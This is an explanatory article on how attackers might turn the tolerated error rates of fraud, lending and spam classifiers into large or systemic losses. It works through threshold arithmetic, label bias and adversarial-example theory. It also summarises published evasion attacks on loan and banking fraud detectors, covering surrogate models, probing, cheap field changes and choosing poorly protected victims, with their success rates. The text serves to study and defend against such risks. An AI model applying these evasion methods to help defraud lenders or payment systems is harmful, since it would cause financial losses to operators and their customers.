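# Can attackers turn the small error rates of automated decision systems into systemic failures?

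## What does it mean to tolerate errors in an automated decision system?

An automated decision system is software that scores a case and acts on the score without a person deciding that case. Banks use such systems to open accounts and grant loans, payment firms to clear card purchases, benefit agencies to pay claims, and online platforms to remove posts and ban accounts. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, also apply the term to software that only assists a human decision-maker. All of these systems make mistakes, and their operators normally accept some share of wrong decisions, called the tolerated error rate, because removing them would cost more than leaving them in.

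Tolerating a small error rate is fairly easy to justify when the errors fall more or less at random. It is harder to justify when an adversary chooses inputs to obtain a wrong decision, because an adversary who finds one error may be able to use it again. Whether this can cause a whole lending programme, benefit scheme or platform to fail depends in part on what the error rate measures.

### From application to action

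Suppose someone applies online for a loan. They enter their income, employment status, phone number and address, and the lender's software adds other facts, such as whether the phone number is valid and how many applications have recently come from the same postcode. A model, which is a formula the lender has fitted to past applications, turns all of this into a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the application is fraudulent. The lender has set a threshold of 0.05, and the system approves applications that score below it. This application scores 0.03, so the system approves the loan and pays out the money without any employee reading the form.

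The inputs in this example resemble those in *Turning the Tables* (Jesus, Pombal and colleagues, 2022), which describes a data set modelled on real account applications at a large consumer bank. Fraudsters in that setting impersonate a real person or invent one, quickly use up the account's credit line, and leave the bank with the whole loss.

The system can make two kinds of error. If the applicant with the score of 0.03 is a fraudster, the approval is a missed case (a false negative). If an honest applicant scores 0.07 and the system refuses the loan, the refusal is a false alarm (a false positive). The expected number of each depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are fraudulent. In the bank's data, the base rate varied between 0.85% and 1.5% from month to month. The invented lender below receives 100,000 applications, 1% of them fraudulent.

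| | Fraudulent (1,000) | Legitimate (99,000) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System blocks | 580 caught | 4,950 false alarms |
| System approves | 420 missed cases | 94,050 correct approvals |

This table gives several different error rates. The system misses 42% of the fraud, but those misses make up only 0.42% of its decisions. It blocks 5% of honest applicants, who are so numerous that they make up about nine in ten of the people it blocks. Counting both kinds of error, 5.4% of its decisions are wrong, whereas a lender that approved everybody would be wrong only 1% of the time. For this reason, *FairGBM* (2022), which used the real bank's data, rejects overall accuracy as a measure and reports the share of fraud caught at a fixed rate of false alarms.

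The gap between a system's overall error rate and the share of fraud it misses grows as fraud becomes rarer. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) reports results on about 1.43 million transactions, of which roughly 0.12% were laundering. One model caught 64 laundering transactions, missed 1,633, and raised only 8 false alerts. Its overall error rate was therefore about 0.12%, even though it missed 96% of the laundering. Readers can learn almost nothing about how much fraud gets past a system from a low error rate alone.

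### Why operators accept errors

Fraudulent and honest applications can look alike, because some thieves submit tidy forms and some honest people have new phone numbers and irregular incomes. If the invented lender raises its threshold from 0.05 to 0.20, false alarms might drop from 4,950 to 450 while missed frauds rise from 420 to 750. Lowering the threshold to 0.01 might cut missed frauds to 150, but the lender would turn away 24,150 honest people, about a quarter of all honest applicants. Moving the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other, though a better model can reduce both.

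The Rwandan comparison is a real example of this trade-off. Its fixed rules caught 525 laundering transactions, eight times as many as the model, but they also raised about 152,000 false alerts. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of fraud detection for AI agents that spend money, refitted one detector for several review budgets (the share of cases the operator is willing to have reviewed). The detector caught 26% of the fraud at a budget of 1%, 44% at both 5% and 10%, and 69% at 20%.

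Operators balance false alarms against missed cases in different ways. According to Jesus and colleagues, clients of fraud-detection firms typically cap false alarms at 5%, because customers may leave a bank that wrongly accuses them. *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026) describes a similar cap for payments, where the operator keeps re-estimating the threshold from recent scores so that false alarms stay within the cap as traffic changes. The number of missed cases is then whatever results from the cap, rather than something the operator chooses. The law can also allow for some errors, as when EU payment rules let a provider skip an extra identity check while its fraud rate stays below a set level.

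Sometimes an organization tolerates errors because its staff don't have time to check every case. At OCBC, a bank in Singapore, a model that looks for money mules (people whose accounts pass on the proceeds of fraud) scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, and the analysts can investigate about 100. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bank sends analysts only the cases that score at least 0.8. About one in five known mules score lower, which the paper calls "a deliberate design choice". Analysts make the final decision on the flagged cases, but the software in effect decides the thousands of others without human review.

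Card payments add a time limit. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues, 2022) explains that the check that runs during a purchase has about a tenth of a second. Operators tune this check to avoid blocking genuine payments and leave a large part of the fraud for slower checks afterwards.

### The cost-minimising threshold

If an operator can put a price on each kind of error, the best threshold follows from a short calculation, which Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set out in general form. Let p be the probability that a case is fraudulent, C_fa the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a missed case, and count correct decisions as free. Blocking the case goes wrong only if it is legitimate, so the expected cost of blocking is (1 − p) × C_fa. Approving it goes wrong only if it is fraudulent,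 so the expected cost of approving is p × C_miss. Blocking is cheaper when

(1 − p) × C_fa < p × C_miss,

and solving for p gives the rule: block when

p > C_fa / (C_fa + C_miss).

Suppose a missed case costs the hypothetical lender $9,500 and a false alarm costs it $500 in lost profit and goodwill. The threshold is then 500 / (500 + 9,500) = 0.05. For the applicant who scored 0.03, the expected cost is 0.03 × $9,500 = $285 for approval and 0.97 × $500 = $485 for refusal, so the lender should approve. At a score of 0.07, the expected cost is $665 for approval and $465 for refusal, so the lender should refuse, even though the applicant is 93% likely to be honest. The three thresholds compare as follows over all 100,000 applications.

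| Threshold | Missed cases | False alarms | Share of decisions that are wrong | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 150 | 24,150 | 24.3% | $13.5 million |
| 0.05 | 420 | 4,950 | 5.4% | $6.5 million |
| 0.20 | 750 | 450 | 1.2% | $7.4 million |

At a threshold of 0.20, the lender makes less than a quarter as many errors as it does at the cheapest threshold, but it loses more money.

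Elkan's formula can also be used in reverse, to work out from a threshold how much weight it gives each kind of error. Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023), in *FiFAR*, used the synthetic version of the bank's data and chose a threshold of 0.051 because it gave 5% false alarms. It caught 57.9% of the fraud. By Elkan's formula, that threshold treats one missed case as being as bad as about 18.6 false alarms. A bank that caps its false alarm rate therefore gives wrongful refusals a relative weight, even if it has never explicitly chosen one. When false alarms are the worse error, the threshold rises. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) gives the example of a false alarm four times as bad as a missed case, which puts the threshold at 0.8. By the same arithmetic, Meta's 95% threshold for banning suspected scam advertisers would treat a wrongful ban as 19 times as bad as leaving a scammer in place.

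*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) points out that the costs of errors often vary from case to case, and that each case then needs its own threshold. In Elkan's card example, refusing a legitimate purchase costs $20 and approving a fraudulent one costs the amount of the purchase. If only those two costs count, the system should refuse a $100 purchase when the probability of fraud is above about 0.17, and a $2,000 purchase when it is above about 0.01, so smaller purchases are checked less strictly.

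The rule depends on some assumptions that may fail. It counts only the operator's costs, so it includes harm to a refused applicant only to the extent that the harm affects the operator. That harm can fall unevenly. The most accurate models that Jesus and colleagues tried were more than three times as likely to flag honest applicants over 50 as honest younger ones.

The scores must also be calibrated, so that, for example, about 5% of cases scored 0.05 are fraudulent. If 8% of applications scored 0.04 are fraudulent, the invented lender approves each of them at an expected cost of $760, when refusal would have cost $460. According to *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026), a fixed cost threshold cannot guarantee error rates when the probabilities are poor.

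The calculation also treats p as a property of the case that does not change once the lender has chosen its threshold. *Queue & AI* (2026) notes that adversaries who learn which cases get little scrutiny can concentrate just below the threshold. The calculation is then based on a mix of cases that no longer exists.

### Why the measured rate may be too low

To calculate any of these figures, someone must find out afterwards which cases were fraudulent. The confirmed answer for a case is called its label, and missing labels tend to make the operator's results look better than they are.

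An approved fraud that nobody discovers goes into the records as a correct approval. Suppose 120 of the invented lender's 420 missed cases never come to light. The lender then counts only 300 missed cases and believes it catches 66% of fraud, when it actually catches 58%. It also measures the base rate of fraud as 0.88% instead of 1%.

How many errors stay hidden probably depends on whether anyone has a reason to complain. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) assumes that it eventually becomes clear whether an approved case was fraudulent. That is plausible for a stolen card if the owner reads the statements, but *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) observes that some owners rarely do. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) adds that investigators can overlook well-hidden fraud. Loan fraud is also hard to recognize because an invented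 borrower and a borrower who has lost a job both stop paying, and a lender may write off both as ordinary bad debt.

In reporting the OCBC figures, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the accounts labelled honest include undetected mules. They also calculated their "one in five" from reviewed cases, so the true share of mules that the model misses may well be higher. The bank's calibration test is also limited by a lack of labelled cases. Scores above 0.8 match the observed rate of mules closely, with an average gap of about two percentage points, but each band of scores below 0.8 held eight labelled cases or fewer, too few to judge. The bank can therefore check its probabilities only in the range where it already raises alerts, and all the mules it misses score below that range.

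Operators miss false alarms for a different reason. A refused applicant never gets the chance to repay, so the lender cannot learn that the refusal was a mistake. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* simulated a system that records its refusals as fraud and trains later models on those records. The operator in the simulation believed that the false alarm rate was 5%, but the true rate was much higher. Approving a random sample of cases regardless of their score would give an unbiased measurement, but the operator would have to let some fraud through on purpose.

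An automated system's errors also take time to discover. Nguyen and colleagues measured how long a real card system took to block a compromised card after the first fraud on it. The system blocked only 1% of these cards within an hour, 30% within a day, and a large majority within a week to ten days. Cardholders reported some frauds weeks later. Errors in lending take longer to discover, since a borrower may default months after the decision. If a lender waits 90 days before it counts a loan as good, the error rate it publishes in April describes loans made in January. It could count sooner, but then it would count some recent frauds as good loans. It could also drop recent cases from its data, but *FPR Estimation for Fraud Detection in the Presence of Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2023) notes that this would remove the most useful evidence about what fraudsters are doing now.

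According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), delayed labels make the measured rate out of date, but they bias it only if their arrival depends on the system's decision or the true answer. In fraud, the arrival of labels usually depends on both.

Operators try to detect problems before the true outcomes are known by watching for changes in the inputs. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher, tested this on about 590,000 transactions with simulated waits of 30 to 180 days. The monitoring caught every simulated shift in the transactions' features, but none of the shifts that changed only the link between those features and fraud. The second result follows more from logic than from the data, since monitoring only the inputs can't detect a change that leaves them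 the same. A careful fraudster would try to cause that kind of change.

### When a failure counts as systemic

A large loss is a systemic failure only if one flaw caused it across many decisions and the programme, market or platform stopped performing its function.

The invented lender loses about $4 million to its 420 missed cases. If 420 unrelated fraudsters each got through by chance, no single flaw links the losses, and the lender allowed for them when it chose its threshold. If instead one group discovers that a certain false employment record always produces a score of 0.03, and uses it to obtain 2,000 loans, the lender loses $19 million because of one flaw. If the lender repairs the flaw, absorbs the loss and goes on lending, this is a costly fraud but not a systemic failure. If it runs out of money, or has to close its online business to honest borrowers for months, the third condition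 holds too.

"Large" should be measured against the operator's budget or capital and the loss it had planned for. The third condition takes more judgement. A benefit scheme can stop doing its job while still sending out payments, if most of the money goes to people who aren't entitled to it or if the checks shut out people who are. A suspension of a few days would hardly meet the condition, but there is no sharp line between that and a suspension of several months.

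Some authors use "systemic" more loosely, for any large total loss. Nguyen and colleagues cite €1.8 billion in fraudulent transactions in 2018 on cards issued in the Single Euro Payments Area. That total is systemic in the looser sense but fails the stricter test, because it adds up many separate thefts and people kept paying by card.

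## Why can a low error rate still permit a large loss?

When an attacker can repeat a wrong decision, the loss depends mostly on how often they repeat it and for how long.

### Errors by chance and errors on purpose

A hypothetical lender is larger and more accurate than the one in the previous section. It decides 1,000,000 applications a year, of which 1%, or 10,000, are fraudulent. It misses 5% of the frauds and so pays out 500 fraudulent loans. These cost it $10,000 each, or $5 million a year.

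If every fraud has the same 5% chance of getting through, independently of the others, this total varies little from year to year. The number of missed frauds has a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 22, so in 19 years out of 20 the lender would miss between 457 and 543 frauds and lose between $4.6 million and $5.4 million. A lender with a hundredth of the volume would expect five missed frauds and could easily see two or eight. Chance errors average out as volume grows, so a large lender can budget for fraud as a fairly predictable expense.

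Suppose an attacker sends the large lender invented applications until it accepts one. Each application is a probe, an input sent to learn how the system responds. If each has a 5% chance of success, the attacker needs 20 probes on average. The attacker then reuses the accepted profile under new names 200 times a day for 30 days. The lender approves 6,000 more loans and loses another $60 million, 12 times its usual annual loss. The extra loans amount to about 275 standard deviations, so bad luck could not have produced them.

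Not counting the few probes, the lender has received 16,000 fraudulent applications in the year and missed 6,500 of them. The share of fraud it misses has risen from 5% to about 41%, and during the month of the attack it was close to 89%. As a share of all decisions, though, missed frauds have risen only from 0.05% to 0.65%.

The lender's software worked the same way throughout. Its 5% miss rate was an average over the frauds that people happened to send, but once the attacker had found a kind of application that passes, they sent only that kind. A real lender might well notice 200 similar applications a day, even though they add only about 7% to its traffic. It would probably learn little from the loans themselves within 30 days.

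### What the size of the loss depends on

The general form of the example is

loss = rate of reuse × exposure window × gain per use,

where the exposure window is the time between the first use of the error and its closure. Here that is 200 a day × 30 days × $10,000 = $60 million. The formula treats the attacker's gain as equal to the lender's loss, which is roughly right for an unsecured loan that nobody repays.

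The formula does not include the error rate. The table shows how the two kinds of loss change when the lender improves one thing at a time.

| Change | Yearly loss from chance errors | Loss from the attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $5 million | $60 million |
| Miss rate halved to 2.5% | $2.5 million | $60 million, after about 40 probes |
| Exposure window cut to 3 days | $5 million | $6 million |
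| Reuse held to 20 loans a day | $5 million | $6 million |

A better model helps against the attack if it happens to fix the particular error the attacker found. Otherwise, it only lengthens the attacker's search for an error.

The length of the search matters because probes cost money. Let s be the cost of one probe, p the chance that a probe succeeds, g the gain per use and c the attacker's own cost per use, such as a stolen identity and a bank account to receive the money. The search takes 1/p probes on average, so the attack pays when

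rate of reuse × exposure window × (g − c) > s / p.

Suppose a probe costs $50 and each use costs $500. The attacker spends about $1,000 on the search and nets 6,000 × $9,500 = $57 million. Searching is worthwhile only if the success rate, p, is above the cost of a probe divided by the total profit from using the error. A fraudster who can use an error only once needs p to be above $50 / $9,500, or about 0.5%. With 6,000 uses, the break-even rate falls to about one in 1.1 million.

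A lender therefore can't realistically make its model accurate enough to remove the incentive. But some other limit would stop the attacker long before the success rate fell that low. At one in 1.1 million, the attacker would have to send more probes than the number of applications the lender normally receives in a year, and somebody would notice. The condition also leaves out the risk of arrest, which an attacker would weigh too.

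### The chance of success over many attempts

An average of 20 probes does not guarantee success by the twentieth. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then k attempts in a row all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Chance per attempt | 20 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 64% | 99% | almost 100% |
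| 1% | 18% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 63% |

The formula requires the attempts to be independent and p to stay the same, and real probes often violate both conditions. A system that always gives the same answer to the same input will refuse all 20 copies of an application if it refuses the first. Similar applications also tend to fail together. Suppose half of all fraud techniques get through 10% of the time and the other half never do. The average miss rate is still 5%, but an attacker who picks one technique at random and tries it 20 times has only a 44% chance of succeeding at least once. The lender may also become stricter after refusing several applications from one device, which lowers p as the attacker continues.

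Other dependencies between attempts help the attacker. Someone who compares refusals can work out which fields caused them and choose the next probe accordingly, so the chance of success rises with each attempt. The formula is best treated as a baseline for an unmonitored attacker who learns nothing from earlier attempts. The next section covers measured success rates.

### How close errors lie to ordinary cases

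An attacker could start with an application that the lender refuses and alter it until it passes, instead of sending a new one each time. The change needed may be small. Three theoretical papers from 2018 treat a case as a point in a space with one dimension for each number that describes it. They show that in some spaces with very many dimensions, a small change to almost any case is enough to cause an error.

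In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied an artificial task with two spheres, one inside the other, in 500 dimensions. They trained a neural network on 50 million points to tell which sphere a point lies on, and it made no errors on another 20 million. They then searched for errors by moving points along their own sphere, so that the correct answer never changed. They found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, whose radius is 1. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart.

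They also proved a bound that holds for every possible model on this task. If a model gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most roughly

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, this gives 2.33 / 22.4, or about 0.10. For an error rate of one in a million, it gives about 0.21. Cutting the error rate ten-thousandfold only doubles the distance.

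In high dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to any given equator. Errors would be farthest from the other points if they were all gathered into a round cap at one pole. But even a cap covering 1% of the surface stretches almost to the equator, where most points are, so most points are still close to an error.

The bound applies only to models that make errors. One of the networks Gilmer and colleagues trained reached a perfect solution, and *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that a different method gives a near-perfect classifier for the same spheres from a modest amount of data. The number of dimensions also matters. With fewer than 100, the search found no errors, though it may have missed some.

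Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the argument from spheres to any "concentrated" space. In such a space, if one takes any set that holds at least half of the probability and adds every point within a short distance b of it, the enlarged set holds nearly all of the probability. Their proof has two steps:

1. Suppose that half or more of all cases lay further than b from every error. Enlarging that set of cases by b would cover nearly everything, including part of the error region. Some of those cases would then lie within b of an error after all, which is a contradiction. So more than half of all cases lie within b of an error.
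2. Those cases now form a set with more than half of the probability. Enlarging it by a second short distance covers almost every case.

One space that qualifies is a record made up of n independent fields, with distance measured as the number of fields changed. This looks a little like a loan application, so it is worth putting numbers in. The bound that Mahloujifar and colleagues use for such records is

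share of cases within b changes of an error ≥ 1 − e^(−b²/n) / μ.

If a system misses 5% of fraudulent cases, then μ = 0.05 for those cases. For pictures with 150,528 pixel values, the bound guarantees that at least half of the cases are within 746 changes of an error, or 0.5% of the values. For loan records with 30 fields, the same guarantee requires 11 changes, more than a third of the fields. An attacker might need far fewer changes, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

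The proofs show that nearby errors exist but not how to find them. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) gives a method that finds them in polynomial time (a running time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem) when the records have independent fields and the error rate is not negligible. Even when the computation is feasible, the method could require far more live applications than a lender would let one person file.

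Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, started from a different place. They did not assume a small error region. They assumed that the cases in each class are spread out, with a limit on how densely they can bunch together at any point. On a sphere, any class to which the classifier assigns no more than half of the surface then has the following property. A random case from it is either misclassified already or lies within a distance ε of a point that the classifier puts in another class, with a probability of at least

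1 − V × √(π/8) × e^(−(n − 1)ε²/2),

where V is the highest density of the class relative to an even spread. With many dimensions and a moderate V, the last term almost vanishes. If the class is bunched tightly enough, V becomes so large that the formula guarantees nothing.

In their experiments, this bunching mattered more than the number of dimensions. Small photographs of objects, with 3,072 numbers each, were much easier to push into the wrong class than enlarged handwritten digits with 3,136 numbers, whose neighbouring pixels are nearly always alike. Shafahi and colleagues concluded that the question in their title is "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the strength of the attacker and how one measures a change. They also noted that a classifier may escape the bound if it can answer "don't know". A lender does something similar when it sends doubtful cases to staff, although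 an attacker could then flood them with such cases.

These theorems apply poorly to loan and payment records, which usually have dozens of fields, while an image has many thousands of values. The fields are also related, as income is to occupation and rent is to postcode, so the records cluster instead of spreading uniformly. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) describes several of the earlier results as holding for points spread uniformly over a sphere, ball or cube.

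The bounds can be loose even for images. On handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error region that covered 1% of cases at an average distance of 6.59. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. Geometry alone does not explain why its errors were so close, and better training could have moved them farther away without reducing their number.

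A fraudster also has little reason to keep changes small. Someone who alters a photograph may want it to look the same to a person, but someone who invents a borrower can change every field at once. The fraudster's limit is how hard each change is to make, since a false job title is easy to type while a long repayment history can take years to build. So the theorems do not show that a lender with a low error rate has errors close to most applications, and a lender whose errors are all far away in this geometric sense could still lose a lot of money.

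### Games between an attacker and a classifier

Two well-known models replace distance with cost. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. Each change the adversary makes to a spam message's features has a cost, and getting the message through brings a fixed gain. The adversary looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that would make the filter accept the message, and makes them only if they cost less than the gain. This is the comparison between g and c in the lender example, applied to one message at a time.

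The test of the model used 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. The filter was a naive Bayes classifier, which adds up the evidence from each word as if words occurred independently. Without an adversary, it missed 94 of the 481 spam messages. When the adversary could add up to 20 harmless words to each message, the filter missed all 481. When the adversary could only replace words with synonyms, the filter missed 408. The filter's catch rate of about 80% on ordinary spam did not predict how it would do against messages written to pass it.

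Dalvi and colleagues also built a filter that accounts for the manipulation. For each incoming message, it identifies the spam messages that the adversary would have changed into that message, and counts their probability as evidence of spam. It missed 93 spam messages when the adversary added words and 164 when the adversary used synonyms, with at most one false alarm. So an informed defender could undo most of the damage, at least against an adversary who behaved exactly as Dalvi and colleagues assumed.

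Dalvi and colleagues also assume that each side knows all of the other's costs and gains. The adversary knows the filter's probabilities for every word, but believes the filter does not account for adversaries. Dalvi and colleagues concede that complete knowledge is unlikely in practice, but think each side could often make a rough guess.

When the game continued for more rounds, it never settled. If a word helped spam get past the filter in one round, the filter counted it as a sign of spam in the next, so the adversary dropped it. Once the word had disappeared from spam, the filter stopped counting it against a message, and the adversary used it again. If fraud works in a similar way, an error that a lender has fixed may return when the lender retrains its model on newer data.

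*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models people who change their own data to get a better result, whether or not they are being dishonest. One player, Jury, publishes a classifier. The other, Contestant, knows the classifier and the cost of each possible change, and then decides whether to change their data. Acceptance is worth +1 and rejection −1, so a Contestant who would otherwise be rejected makes a change only if it leads to acceptance and costs less than 2. Jury aims to classify people correctly according to their original data.

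One example is a school that admits children partly by the number of books at home. Suppose the school wants families with at least 100 books, and any family would buy up to 40 more to win a place. If the school publishes a threshold of 100, every family with 60 or more gets in. If it publishes 140, only families who started with at least 100 can reach it. The school's decisions are then correct, but some well-qualified families have had to buy books just to win a place. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) counts the effort that qualified people actually spend in this way as a harm in its own right.

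Raising the threshold works well when the cost of a change depends only on separate values for the starting point and the end point, as with books. For such costs, Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method that comes arbitrarily close to the best possible accuracy. For costs in general, they prove that even closely approximating the best classifier is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method exists. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) uses their definition of the game and also describes finding the global optimum as computationally intractable.

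They also tried the method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of which were spam. It beat a standard classifier even when spammers manipulated the system only slightly and the assumed costs were partly wrong. But the spammers in this test were simulated, and the researchers chose the costs by judgement.

Neither model accounts for an attacker reusing the same error across many cases. Both compare the cost of changing one case with the gain from that case, and both assume the attacker can learn how the classifier works at no cost. In the lender example, learning this is the main obstacle, and the attacker spreads the cost over 6,000 loans. The models therefore describe the exploitation of a known error better than the search for one.

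Lenders rarely publish their models, and some rely on this secrecy for protection. Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution", since details can leak and outsiders can often infer them from the decisions. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek had earlier rejected as unrealistic the assumption that an attacker knows the classifier perfectly, and studied one who has to learn about it by reverse engineering. They found efficient ways to do this for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the sum with a threshold, and demonstrated these methods on real spam data.

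## How hard is it to find an error that can be used again?

The attacker in the lender example needed about 20 probes to find an error. In published experiments, the number ranges from zero to several thousand for a single case, depending on what the attacker can see and change. Most of these experiments test whether an attacker can get a refused case accepted. Fewer test whether the same trick works on other cases, although that has a greater effect on the size of the loss.

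### Loan and payment records

Many methods for attacking classifiers come from research on images and keep each change as small as possible, which a fraudster has little reason to do. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) gives the example of a fraudster who raises a payment from $200 to $2,000 and still has it accepted.

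In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021) adapted three attacks designed for image classifiers to a public set of 1,000 German loan applications. They trained a model that refused any application with a risk score above 0.192, then tried to make it accept 82 applications it had correctly refused. The attacks could query the model freely.

At first, all three attacks failed every time because they assumed a threshold of 0.5 and stopped as soon as the score fell below it. This lender's threshold was much lower. Once the researchers supplied the real threshold, the attacks succeeded every time, but they filled many fields with impossible values, such as negative counts. For one attack, 87% of the values were unrealistic. The researchers corrected these values and locked four fields that they assumed an applicant could not directly change: age, credit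 history, guarantors, and a field that combines sex and marital status. All three attacks still succeeded every time. In one case, changing only the status of the applicant's checking account lowered the score from 0.275 to 0.127.

A successful application may still have to get past a human reviewer. Cartella and colleagues assumed that reviewers mainly look at 10 of the 20 fields, and made the attacks avoid those fields where possible. For one attack, this cut the number of changes to reviewed fields from 592 to 214 across all the applications. No real reviewers took part, so the experiment doesn't show whether a person would miss the remaining changes.

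The researchers also attacked a live system, which they did not identify for security reasons. They prepared 44 fraudulent transactions using a surrogate model, which imitates a system the attacker can't inspect. The live system gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the original transactions and automatically accepted six of the 44, or 13.6%. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 27%. The live test also used different data from the German loans, so the drop from 100% to 13.6% may not be due only to live systems being harder to attack. Still, one acceptance in about seven submissions would be enough for many fraudsters.

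Surrogates are harder to use against banks that rely on aggregated features, which combine a payment with the customer's earlier ones. Examples are the total the customer has sent in the past 30 days and whether the recipient is new. An attacker might work out which feature values would pass and then find that no payment produces them.

*Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) solves this problem by starting with the payment. The attacker varies the payment's amount and time, the only features an attacker can freely choose, computes the aggregated values for each candidate, and sends only the payments that a surrogate model accepts. The attacker doesn't have to probe the bank's system, but the attack takes a lot of preparation. It requires an old set of banking data to train the surrogate, a month of the victim's payment history,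 and the means to make payments in the victim's name.

The researchers tested the attack on about a million real payments from one bank. The data contained no known frauds, so they added invented ones modelled on real schemes. Each detector flagged the 1% of payments it rated riskiest. The table gives the results for an attacker who knows nothing about the detector. The ranges cover three strategies, from up to 20 payments of €2,500 to up to five payments of €15,000 per victim.

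| Detector | Ordinary invented frauds caught | Crafted frauds missed | Victims for whom it caught at least one crafted fraud |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 96% | 60–63% | 68–93% |
| XGBoost (decision trees built in sequence) | 94% | 80–87% | 26–69% |
| Anomaly detection plus analysts' feedback | 90% | 54–84% | 36–100% |
| Neural network | 87% | 85–89% | 22–44% |
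| Logistic regression | 46% | 98–100% | 0–5% |
| Banksealer, a system in use at the bank | 12% | 75–95% | 6–26% |

The random forest results are the most informative, since it missed only 4% of the ordinary frauds but about 60% of the crafted ones. The results for logistic regression and Banksealer mean less, because both already missed most of the ordinary frauds. Carminati and colleagues also left Banksealer on settings chosen by the bank's analysts, but tuned the other detectors.

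Partial inside knowledge made little difference. The neural network missed 85–93% of the crafted frauds when the attacker also knew which features the bank computed, compared with 85–89% when the attacker didn't. An attacker with a complete copy of the detector was never caught, because they could test every payment on it in advance.

The last column shows that repetition can also work against the attacker. Although the random forest missed most individual payments, it caught at least one payment in 93% of the attacks that used many small payments. It did worse against attacks that used a few large payments, which gave it fewer chances to catch one.

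Attackers can also choose their victims. *FRAUDability* (Doytshman, Momiyama and colleagues, 2023) used more than three million purchases on an e-commerce platform to predict which customers' accounts a fraud detector protects poorly. Choosing those accounts instead of random ones raised the profit from crafted frauds by 30%, and from frauds inserted at random by 166%. Between 92% and 98% of the crafted frauds went undetected, but the researchers had built the target detector themselves, to the same design as the attacker's surrogate. The difference between accounts is probably a more useful result than the evasion rate, because a platform may hardly protect some customers even when its average miss rate is low.

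### What an attack costs

Kireev and colleagues assign a dollar cost to each change. Their attacker can submit any number of test cases and sees the model's exact score for each. The attacker tries every possible single-field change, keeps the one that moves the score furthest per dollar, and repeats this until the model gives the wrong answer or the budget runs out.

In a dataset of about 600,000 financial transactions, the attacker could change the card type, the email domain and the device. Across three kinds of model, the attack succeeded on an average of 45% of correctly classified transactions with a budget of $10, 57% with $30, and 68% with no limit. The average profit per successful attack ranged from about $10 to $125, depending on the model.

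An attack can succeed far less often when its cost is limited to what the attacker stands to gain. On a set of about 3,400 Twitter accounts, where the task was to detect bots, the attack succeeded 80% of the time with a budget of $1,000 but only 22% of the time under that limit, so most of the errors weren't worth exploiting.

These profits depend on the researchers' estimates of what each change would cost, and they leave out the cost of the search. Finding one successful case takes thousands of model calls. At a hypothetical 10 cents per call, 2,000 calls would cost $200, which is more than the average profit against the model that was most profitable to attack. The attack would then pay only if the attacker could search on a copy of the model or use the same changes on many transactions. Kireev and colleagues ran a new search for each transaction, so their results don't show how often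 one set of changes works on other transactions.

The researchers also tried removing every field that the attacker could edit, which makes this kind of attack impossible. Accuracy barely fell for the Twitter accounts, from 77.5% to 77.3%, but it fell from 75.5% to 68.5% for the transactions and from 68.0% to 55.6% for a set of home-loan applications, where guessing would have scored 50%. The bot detector relied little on the fields that a bot's owner could buy, such as likes and retweets, but the loan model got most of its predictive power from fields that the researchers assumed an applicant could alter.

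The two studies also differ on which models are easy to attack. Logistic regression was by far the weakest model in the bank experiment, but on the financial transactions, where it was only 62% accurate, it was at least 50 percentage points harder to attack than a neural network. Operators can't assume that a type of model that resisted attack on someone else's data will also resist it on theirs.

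### Single words that change a classification

Loan forms restrict what an applicant can write, but someone who posts a message can word it almost however they like. The spam experiment by Dalvi and colleagues let the adversary add up to 20 words to a message. *Single Word Change is All You Need* (Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues, 2024) found that a significant share of the successful attacks produced by existing methods change only one word.

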